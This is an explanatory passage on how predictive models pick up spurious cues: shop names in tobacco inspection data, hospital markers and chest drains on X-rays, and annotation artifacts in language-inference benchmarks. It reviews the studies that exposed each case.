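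The analytics team responded by looking at the address instead of the licence. If a licence had changed hands but several agencies kept recording the same kinds of violation at that location, the shop had probably been flipped. Flowers reported a fivefold increase in detections. The same questions about coverage and comparison apply to this figure, but the approach makes sense because a pattern of violations at an address is harder to change. A seller can repaint a sign in an afternoon and get a new licence for a few thousand dollars, but to escape the pattern they would have to move or stop breaking the rules.

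### Shops that nobody inspects

An inspection may catch a seller, and it also produces a label that can help train the next model. If the inspectors visit only the 150 shops with the word in their names, they will find 90 sellers but learn nothing about the other 850 shops, which include 110 more sellers.

The result depends on how the analysts treat the uninspected shops. If they count these shops as clean, all 90 sellers in the data will have the word in their names, and a model trained on the data will rate every shop without the word as safe. If they leave these shops out, every shop in the data will have the word, so no model could learn whether the word matters. In both cases the 90 sellers now have a new violation on file, so a shop's past violations also become a partial proxy for its name. A held-out test wouldn't reveal these problems, because its examples would come from the same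 inspections.

Real inspection data have similar gaps. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made more than a million inspections between 2010 and 2019. These covered 74% of the tobacco retailers in business in 2020, so about a quarter had never been inspected. The FDA almost always returned within 12 months to a shop where it had found a violation, which created another opportunity to record a violation there. In some states, inspections were also correlated with neighbourhoods' socioeconomic conditions.

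*Machine Learning for Tangible Effects* (2023) describes a classifier for finding illicit massage businesses from their Google reviews. The researchers took their labels from Rubmaps, a website that lists such businesses, and counted every business not on the site as legal, which they acknowledged was a strong assumption. If some illicit businesses never appeared on the site, the classifier learned to treat them as legal, and those mistakes would have counted as correct predictions in its accuracy score.

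The problem is smaller when inspectors eventually visit everyone. In *Beyond Open Data*, published in Beyond Transparency, Flowers explains that New York's building inspectors followed up every complaint about illegal apartments. The ranking changed only how soon they found the dangerous apartments, so the city measured success by how much it reduced the time residents spent at risk. Chicago's restaurant model likewise changed only the order of inspections. Kannan and colleagues still saw some risk of a feedback loop, because an inspector who noticed that a restaurant was early in the schedule might guess why and be stricter.

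Where inspectors can't visit every shop, they can set aside some visits for shops chosen at random. Suppose the invented city can make 150 visits. Using them all on shops with the word would find 90 sellers. Using 120 on those shops and 30 on random shops from the rest would find about 76. The city would find about 14 fewer sellers, but it could roughly estimate how many it is missing. Thirty visits are too few for a precise estimate, but a year of monthly rounds would show fairly clearly that about 13% of the other shops were sellers. Random visits would also find sellers who had changed their signs.

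### What the word may stand for

The word could predict contraband cigarettes because it is common in a neighbourhood where many shops sell them. *The illegal cigarette market in a socioeconomically deprived inner-city area*, a study of the South Bronx, found that only 19.4% of the tax stamps collected there showed that city and state taxes had been paid. Evasion appeared to be far more common there than in New York as a whole. A word that South Bronx shopkeepers favoured would therefore predict untaxed cigarettes in a citywide dataset, regardless of the word's meaning.

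The figures in the invented city are compatible with this explanation. Suppose that all 150 shops with the word are in one district:

| Location and name | Shops | Sellers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the district, with the word | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| In the district, without the word | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Elsewhere, without the word | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The totals are the same as before: 200 of the 1,000 shops are sellers, and 90 of those sellers have the word in their names. But once you know a shop's district, knowing its name doesn't improve the prediction. Inspectors who choose shops by name will miss 30 sellers in the same district who are just as easy to predict. The analysts could discover this by comparing shops with and without the word within each district, if inspectors had visited both kinds.

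The type of shop could matter in the same way. Silver, Giorgio and colleagues (2016), in *Over-the-counter sales of out-of-state and counterfeit tax stamp cigarettes*, had people buy 830 packs from licensed retailers in 92 randomly selected New York neighbourhoods. Just over 15% of the packs had out-of-state or counterfeit stamps, and these came largely from independent stores. Any word that chains avoid in their names might therefore appear to predict illegal sales.

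It could also stand for the owner's ethnicity, if shopkeepers from one community often use the word. Under the name rule, the 60 honest shops with the word are certain to be inspected, while the other 740 honest shops never will be. If the city instead chose 150 shops at random, each honest shop would have a 15% chance of an inspection. The name rule's hit rate is 60% whether or not the word stands for ethnicity, so the hit rate can't show whether inspectors are in effect choosing shops by ethnicity.

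The researchers who built the massage-business classifier removed the text that mentioned language or ethnicity and found that this did not significantly reduce its accuracy. This is good evidence that the classifier didn't need those particular words, but other words in the reviews might have carried some of the same information.

The most influential feature in Chicago's restaurant model was which group of inspectors had made the previous visit. This feature was predictive but provides little information about the business itself. One group had found critical violations in 40.6% of its inspections and another in 2.4%. Based on the model's published coefficients, the odds of a critical violation were about 17 times as high for a restaurant last visited by the first group as for an otherwise identical one last visited by the second. A critical violation at the restaurant's last inspection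 multiplied the odds by only about 1.5.

The feature did predict citations. In the test data, 43 of the 99 restaurants last visited by the first group received a citation, while 14% of all inspections in the training data led to one. Kannan and colleagues suggested that some inspectors may be stricter, may work in areas with worse restaurants, or both. They recommended dropping the feature because restaurants have no control over who inspects them.

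### Models built on names and sales records

A shop's name is a good guide to what kind of shop it is. In *Open Data for Tobacco Retail Mapping*, Chen, Pulimood and Wang wanted to list the places that sell tobacco, because the United States has no national list and only 37 states required a licence. They collected shop names from the Yellow Pages, broke them into short fragments, and scored each fragment for how typical it was of a category of shop. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, then used the best fragments to predict the category. They trained it on 19,619 retailers outside North Carolina and tested it on 363 inside the state, where it was right 85.15% of the time. Testing in a different state is a tougher check than an ordinary held-out test. But the model predicts only the type of shop, and Chen and colleagues suggested paying online workers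 to check whether each one sold tobacco.

*What is in a food store name?* (2024) describes a similar project at New York City's health department. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to assign food stores to ten overlapping categories by name alone. They used 24,901 labelled stores, removing duplicate names so that none appeared in both the training and test data. The overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71. The model did best on alcohol stores. It found 93% of them, and 97% of the stores it put in that category belonged there. It found only 44% of grocery stores. Many New York shops with "grocery" in the name are really convenience stores with a deli counter.

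The researchers then tried the model on stores in the San Francisco Bay Area. It found only 53% of the alcohol stores there, although 87% of the stores it labeled as alcohol stores were still labeled correctly. They had expected a drop, because grocery stores there can sell a full range of alcohol, so many shops with ordinary grocery names count as alcohol stores. The link the model had learned between names and goods depended partly on New York's rules, so it weakened in the Bay Area without anyone trying to disguise a shop.

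Both projects benefit because owners usually choose names that tell customers what they sell. Someone selling untaxed cigarettes from under the counter has no reason to advertise it to inspectors. Rutgers reports that buyers instead use code phrases such as "special price". Success with ordinary shop types is therefore weak evidence that names would reveal hidden sales. The unlicensed cannabis shops are different because they want passers-by to know what they sell.

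Laqueur and Smirniotis (2025), in *Identifying high-risk firearms dealers*, predict something much closer to illegal sales, using what Californian gun dealers sold and to whom. They combined records of gun sales from 2010 to 2021 with records of guns recovered in crimes. A gun recovered in a crime within a year of its sale is a recognised warning sign of trafficking or illegal dealing. One model predicted which dealers would be in the top 5% in a given year for the number of such guns, and a second predicted which would be in the top 5% for such guns as a share of their sales.

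| Measure | Number of crime guns | Share of sales | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The second measure summarises the hit rate at different levels of coverage, and it is harder to score well on when the cases of interest are rare. The first model's higher scores may partly reflect dealer size, since a dealer who sells many guns will tend to have more of them turn up in crimes even without doing anything wrong. The share of a dealer's sales that turn up in crimes is a fairer measure of risk per gun, and it was harder to predict.

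The leading predictors in *Identifying high-risk firearms dealers* were the previous year's crime-gun sales, the average age of buyers, the proportion of cheap handguns sold and the local rate of gun robberies and assaults. The first resembles the tax violations in the invented city, because it records what happened to guns the dealer had already sold. The local crime rate is more like the shop's name, since an honest dealer in a violent area can do little about it. The labels came from guns recovered in crimes instead of inspections, so a dealer could get a bad label without ever being inspected. The labels still depend on which guns the police recover, and a gun recovered soon after its sale is a reason to look into the dealer but doesn't prove that the dealer broke the law.

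## What did X-ray models learn instead of disease?

The best-known medical example of a spurious feature is a metal marker on chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They tested whether a pneumonia detector trained at one hospital would work at another. It often performed worse at the new hospital, and a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost every time.

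### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The researchers used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

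Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai. Most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two collections.

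The researchers trained the same kind of convolutional network on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They tested each model on patients whose images were not used in training and measured its performance by AUC. AUC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model gives the sick patient the higher score, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
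| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The drops at Indiana were not significant, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise.

In the last row, the model trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 on the NIH part of that test and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part. A model can score higher on the pooled test than on either part if it can tell which hospital each X-ray came from.

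### How the hospital predicts pneumonia

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (96%). Heatmaps showed it was responding partly to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right. These tokens often differed between hospitals.

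Covering the token would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspected the cause was subtle differences in how the hospitals took, processed or compressed their images.

A model that can recognise the hospital can turn this into a good pneumonia score as follows:

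1. In the training data, the odds of pneumonia were about 0.52 to 1 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 1 at NIH. Knowing the hospital therefore changes the odds by a factor of about 43.
2. During training, the model can improve its predictions by raising its estimate for every Mount Sinai image and lowering it for every NIH image, before it has learned anything about lungs.
3. Evidence from the lungs then adjusts this starting point. Suppose a faint shadow triples the odds of pneumonia. The same shadow would give a probability of about 61% at Mount Sinai and under 4% at NIH.
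4. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. If you draw one image with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the hospital alone puts them in the right order. In another 25% of cases, both come from the same hospital and the result is a tie, which counts as half. That gives an AUC of about 0.86.

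Zech and colleagues checked this by scoring a rule that ignored the X-ray and used only the hospital's average pneumonia rate. The rule's AUC on the pooled test was 0.861, higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

Recognizing the hospital improves a model's score only when the test mixes patients from different hospitals. Within Mount Sinai, it raises every patient's predicted risk equally, so it can't help a doctor work out which of them has pneumonia. The jointly trained model appears to have gained a lot from it. Given its scores within each hospital, it could have reached 0.931 only by correctly ordering nearly all pairs of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient.

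Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

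### Varying how common pneumonia was

A network that can identify the hospital won't necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
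| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The models' score on the training hospitals rose whenever the hospital became a better predictor of the label, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia. When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the models no longer scored higher on them than on Indiana. This is the best evidence in the paper that the models used the hospital as a proxy feature.

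Whether the shortcut made the models worse for patients in Indiana is less clear. The scores in the last column suggest that it did, but their 95% intervals are wide (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set and 0.552 to 0.730 for the bottom row). In the main experiment, the jointly trained model had the highest Indiana score of the three, perhaps because it was trained on more varied images. The shortcut certainly inflated the score that a developer would have reported, and it may also have reduced accuracy somewhat elsewhere.

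### COVID-19 detectors

In Zech's data, the hospital predicted the disease imperfectly. Many COVID-19 detectors published in 2020 had a worse problem, because all their positive images came from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset, built in the usual way, combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with the 112,120 NIH images, which were all negative. The second, meant to be cleaner, combined 96,270 negative images from a hospital in Valencia with 1,596 positive ones from hospitals in the same region.

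On held-out images from their own dataset, both detectors had an AUC of about 0.99. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each detector on the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70. Since guessing gives 0.5, the detectors lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Taking the images from one region had not prevented the problem, because the Valencia collections still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

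A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to pick up incidental patterns, transferred no better. The task might also have differed between the two sets of images, because images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while some patients in Valencia had tested positive without visible signs on their X-rays. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only Valencia images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

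Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted:

- the markers for the patient's left or right side
- arrows and other annotations, which appeared only in the images from papers
- the edges and corners of the image
- the diaphragm and the outline of the heart
- the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images.

Radiologists don't routinely look at these areas for signs of COVID-19. The last three probably reflect how technicians positioned the patients and which way the X-rays passed through the body.

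The researchers then edited images to test whether these regions affected the predictions. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the detector's estimate for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive image fell only slightly in percentage terms, from over 99.9% to just under 99%, so other features must also have supported that prediction. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners also raised the estimate, but it stayed below 1%.

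They also trained a second kind of network to redraw COVID-negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. It changed the markers and borders, as well as the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The detectors usually classified the redrawn images as the opposite class. The data therefore contained real signs of COVID-19 alongside cues that were easier to use.

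DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which goes somewhat beyond what they measured. About half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and they argued that some of the rest could come from incidental cues that the datasets shared. They showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both datasets, and that patient position differed between positive and negative images in both. This evidence makes their conclusion plausible but doesn't establish how much each cue contributed. It also shows that a good score at a new hospital can be misleading.

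DeGrave and colleagues published the final version of their audit in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. The hospital would then no longer determine the label, but a model could still use the hospital to predict the label if the proportion of positive images differed between hospitals, as it did in the pneumonia data.

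COVID-19 datasets differed in their flaws. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect only one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. In COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, these networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness alone or by contrast alone. They found neither cue in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets could still contain other cues, such as side markers.

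### The chest drain

A cue can also appear at nearly every hospital. When air leaks into the space around a lung, the lung can collapse, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. Doctors use drains for other conditions too, but a drain is still a clue that a lung has collapsed and that a doctor has already diagnosed it.

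Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a standard network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed-lung images in the test set showed a drain, and the researchers scored the network separately on those with and without one.

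| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. The model did worst on patients with untreated collapsed lungs, who needed it most because the condition can kill and is usually much less dangerous once treated. Hardly any new patients in an emergency department would have a drain, so 0.77 would be a better guide to the model's performance there than 0.87. Zech and colleagues had warned of this problem a year earlier.

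The gap alone doesn't prove that the network was using the drain. Doctors may be more likely to put drains into patients with a large collapse, which would be easier to see even without the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides some further evidence. Earlier work had found that such models performed differently on men and women, and the share of patients with drains also differed by sex. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance between men and women was no longer significant. This is what we would expect if the models were relying on drains, though other differences between the patients could have contributed.

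Testing at another hospital probably wouldn't expose this fault, because doctors there use chest drains too. The test has to separate treated from untreated patients, but public datasets usually don't record who was treated.

### Do large pretrained models have the same problem?

Developers of medical AI now often start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on a big collection of images. The model turns each X-ray into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A developer can then train a small classifier on the embeddings to detect a particular disease. One might hope that a model trained on more varied images would rely less on incidental details such as the make of scanner.

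Models' embeddings of chest X-rays still contain information about the scanner and institution each image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested 18 public models on 20,000 chest X-rays from 79 sites. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings correctly identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of images, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. It identified the institution, out of 37, for 46.6% of images, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one.

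Networks can still identify where a chest X-ray came from after the obvious cues are removed. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained ordinary networks to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, using 100,000 images from each. They cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where markers usually appear. The best network was still about 99% accurate, and it did nearly as well when given only the heart and lungs. Given only thin outlines of the organs, it was 89% accurate, compared with about 25% for guessing. Outlines contain no scanner texture, so this last result may come from differences in the patients, such as their age, or in how they stood.

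Dartmouth Health describes models that predicted from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The knee itself doesn't show this, so the models were presumably using some other property of the image or the patient that correlated with it.

#### Information a model has and information it uses

A disease classifier may ignore much of the information in its embedding. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes this point about information on hospitals, scanners and demographics. For example, *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) examined six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. Small classifiers could recover patients' sex, race and age from the embeddings of all six, but the models' accuracy differed noticeably only by age and, in most cases, little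 by sex or race.

The same study found stronger signs of a shortcut with chest drains. Five of the six models detected collapsed lungs better in images with drains than in images without them. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but this is only weak evidence that it avoids the shortcut, because it detected collapsed lungs no better than chance on the study's main dataset.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a new classifier on the embeddings of one of these models, MedCLIP. Its AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap is much smaller than the 2019 gap, but the two comparisons are probably not equivalent. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have compared patients with and without a collapsed lung within each group, where either all of them had drains or none did. Seeing a drain can't help within either group, so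 a model could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap.

The drain labels are also doubtful. People had marked the drains in images with a collapsed lung, but a neural network had labelled the other images. Sourget and colleagues used the same method. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images themselves, they found three with a visible drain that the labels had missed.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model asked to distinguish normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the main concepts behind its answers was "wiring", which included pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These show that a doctor was already worried about the patient. *RoentMod* (2025) reports that both conventional and foundation models treated signs of one disease as evidence for others, so sicker patients got higher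 scores across diseases. Adding edited X-rays to the training data removed this shortcut.

#### How much do age and sex contribute?

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tried to measure how much disease classifiers gain from information about a patient's age and sex. The basic method is to remove the directions in the embedding that correspond to age and sex, retrain the classifier and measure how far its AUC falls. But the AUC could fall either because the classifier was using age as a proxy for disease, or because the disease changes the image in some of the same ways that ageing does, in which case removing the age directions also removes real evidence of disease.

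To distinguish between these explanations, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, then repeated the procedure on the pairs. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis among these patients. Removing them should therefore not reduce the classifier's performance if it had been using them as a shortcut, but should still reduce it if the disease really does resemble ageing.

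On chest X-rays, removing age and sex initially lowered the AUC by 0.013 to 0.026 for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs. After matching, any remaining drop was smaller than about 0.005, the least the test could reliably detect. Sharma concluded that the models had been using age and sex as shortcuts. The test detected an overlap between age and disease when Sharma planted one in the data, so the lack of a larger drop after matching is not just a failure of the test to detect one.

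These small losses are evidence against the view that such models mostly recognise demographics instead of disease. But they may be underestimates, because the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can read, and a small neural network could still recover age afterwards. Further training can also strengthen the shortcut without changing the AUC. On a small set of eye photographs, in which the healthy people were younger than the patients with glaucoma, adapting a foundation model to the task left its AUC unchanged but nearly doubled how closely its glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes.

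#### Accuracy at new sites

The evidence is mixed on whether these cues harm accuracy elsewhere. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays from one Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. They described each image by its similarity to a fixed set of reference X-rays and averaged the results over the 18 foundation models.

| New collection | Change in AUC compared with Boston |
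| --- | --- |
| VinDr-PCXR (children) | −0.151 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | −0.077 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | −0.040 |
| PadChest (Spain) | −0.001, not significant |
| VinDr-CXR | +0.009, not significant |

The results for PadChest and VinDr-CXR show that classifiers can do as well at a new site even when their embeddings contain plenty of information about scanners and hospitals. The losses elsewhere could have several causes. Children's chests look different from adults', and each collection has its own way of labelling disease. Some of the sites also weren't entirely new to two of the 18 models, whose original training included images from CheXpert, NIH and PadChest.

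For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Rafferty and Rajan trained seven standard network designs on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the others. Performance fell substantially, especially on measures that depend on how many of the flagged patients really have the disease. Those measures also tend to fall simply because a disease is rarer in the new collection. Two radiologists often disagreed with the public labels, so some apparent errors may have been labeling mistakes.

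Researchers have found similar problems outside chest X-rays. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) covers images of tissue samples, and *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) covers brain scans.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cautions that removing all information about the hospital and scanner from these models isn't always beneficial, because the same variables can also correlate with how common or severe a disease is. At Mount Sinai, for instance, a portable scan often meant that the patient was too ill to leave the ward.

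## How do models pass reading and picture tests without doing the task?

Researchers often test whether a model understands language or pictures by asking it questions with known answers. Like X-rays, the wording of these questions can contain incidental cues, which can let a model do well without reading the passage or looking at the picture. One way to check for this is to remove part of the input and measure how well a model still does. This score is called a *partial-input baseline*.

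### Guessing the label from one sentence

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. For example, the premise might be "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock".

| Hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- |
| "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Entailment (it must be true) |
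| "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Neutral (it might be true) |
| "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Contradiction (it can't be true) |

The example comes from SNLI, a large dataset that uses photo captions as premises. For each caption, paid online workers wrote one sentence of each kind. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same method with several genres of text.

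Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using only that sentence's words and word pairs. Judging whether one sentence implies another requires seeing both, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Always the most common label |
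| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

The classifier could do this because the workers had fallen into habits. To contradict a caption quickly, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" also signaled a contradiction, probably because many captions were about dogs. To write a sentence that had to be true, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail, such as a reason or purpose.

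The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They gave an example with two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral one mentioned running "to catch a stick".

No single word explains the classifier's score, since even the words most strongly associated with a label appeared in at most about 8% of that label's sentences. Length was another cue. In SNLI, about half the hypotheses of twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

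A high partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains cues, but a model that sees both sentences might not use them. To check, Gururangan and colleagues called a test example easy if their partial-input classifier got it right and hard if it did not. The best of the three full models they tested classified 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples correctly and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues.

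The gap between the easy and hard examples is evidence for that, but the easy examples may also be easier for a model that does the task properly. If the caption describes a man running and the hypothesis has him asleep, the contradiction is obvious. The 72.7% accuracy on the hard examples shows that the model was using the premise, because the classifier's cues had led to the wrong label on every one of them.

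*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes a different check, in which models trained on both sentences had the premise removed only at test time. BERT and two similar models scored 35 to 36% on MultiNLI, about the same as always choosing the most common label. These scores give little evidence about whether the models had learned the cues, or how they use the hypothesis when the premise is there. The models had never seen an example without a premise, and might have responded to the strange input by giving nearly the same label every time.

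### Tests in which the cue misleads

A better test gives the model the whole input but makes the cue point to the wrong answer. Two papers from 2019 did this with BERT, which was then one of the best language models.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined a test in which a model sees a claim and a reason and has to choose the assumption that connects them. For example:

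- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: Nobody is forced to use it.
- Option 1: Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Option 2: All other search engines redirect to Google.

The answer is option 1. BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao were suspicious of this result because the task seems to require world knowledge that BERT had not been given.

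Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a cue. It appeared in exactly one of the two options in 64% of the examples, and in those cases the option with "not" was correct 61% of the time. Someone who chose that option whenever possible and guessed on the remaining examples would be right about 57% of the time. On the test set alone, this rule was barely better than guessing, so BERT must have used other cues as well. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are".

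When they trained BERT on the options alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%. Adding only the reason raised this to 75%, and adding only the claim raised it to 73%. They added these gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues explained the entire 77%. This sum is not very strong evidence, because it uses the best of 20 runs in each condition and the average scores don't show the same gains.

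Their second experiment is more convincing. For each example, they made a copy with the claim reversed, so that "Google is not a harmful monopoly" became "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the other option became correct. A model that uses only the options will choose the same one both times, so it will be right on one example in each pair and score 50%. On this test, BERT's best run fell from 77% to 53%, and its average was 50%.

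BERT's failure on the new test shows that its original score was no evidence that it understood arguments. Niven and Kao went further and concluded that it had learned nothing about understanding them. But a model that can otherwise follow arguments could also fail the new test by overlooking a "not" in the claim.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied word overlap between the two sentences in natural language inference. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by assuming that a premise implies any sentence made entirely of words from the premise. That assumption gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

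Guessing entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis works well on MultiNLI. Among the training examples with this overlap, 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not. Gururangan and colleagues had found a likely cause in SNLI, where workers seem to have written many entailed sentences by deleting words from the caption used as the premise.

McCoy and colleagues used sentence templates to generate 30,000 new examples. In half of them, it was wrong to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. They also tested two narrower versions of this rule, in which the hypothesis was a run of consecutive words from the premise or a complete clause within it. For instance, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", but doesn't imply that the actor danced. All the models had been trained on MultiNLI, where BERT scored 84%.

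| Overlap between the sentences | BERT when the cue is right | BERT when the cue misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same words, in any order | 95% | 16% |
| Consecutive words | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% |

There were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A model that was just confused by the new sentences should have scored about that on both kinds of example. BERT scored far below 50% when the cue misled and nearly 100% when it didn't, which is what we would expect if it was following the cue. People could do the task. Online workers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both kinds of example, and three linguists averaged 97%.

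The training data seem largely responsible. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like the new ones, BERT scored about 100% on every group, and its MultiNLI score didn't fall. Some of this improvement may have come from memorising the templates. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, the extra training raised accuracy on the misleading examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

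Another response was to collect harder examples. Models given only the hypothesis did poorly on the dataset introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), but so did models given both sentences. A model trained on the dataset scored 43.3% on its second part when given both sentences and 42.6% when given only the hypothesis. A low score with partial input is not enough to make a test good, since the task may just be too hard for the models.

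### Answering without the question

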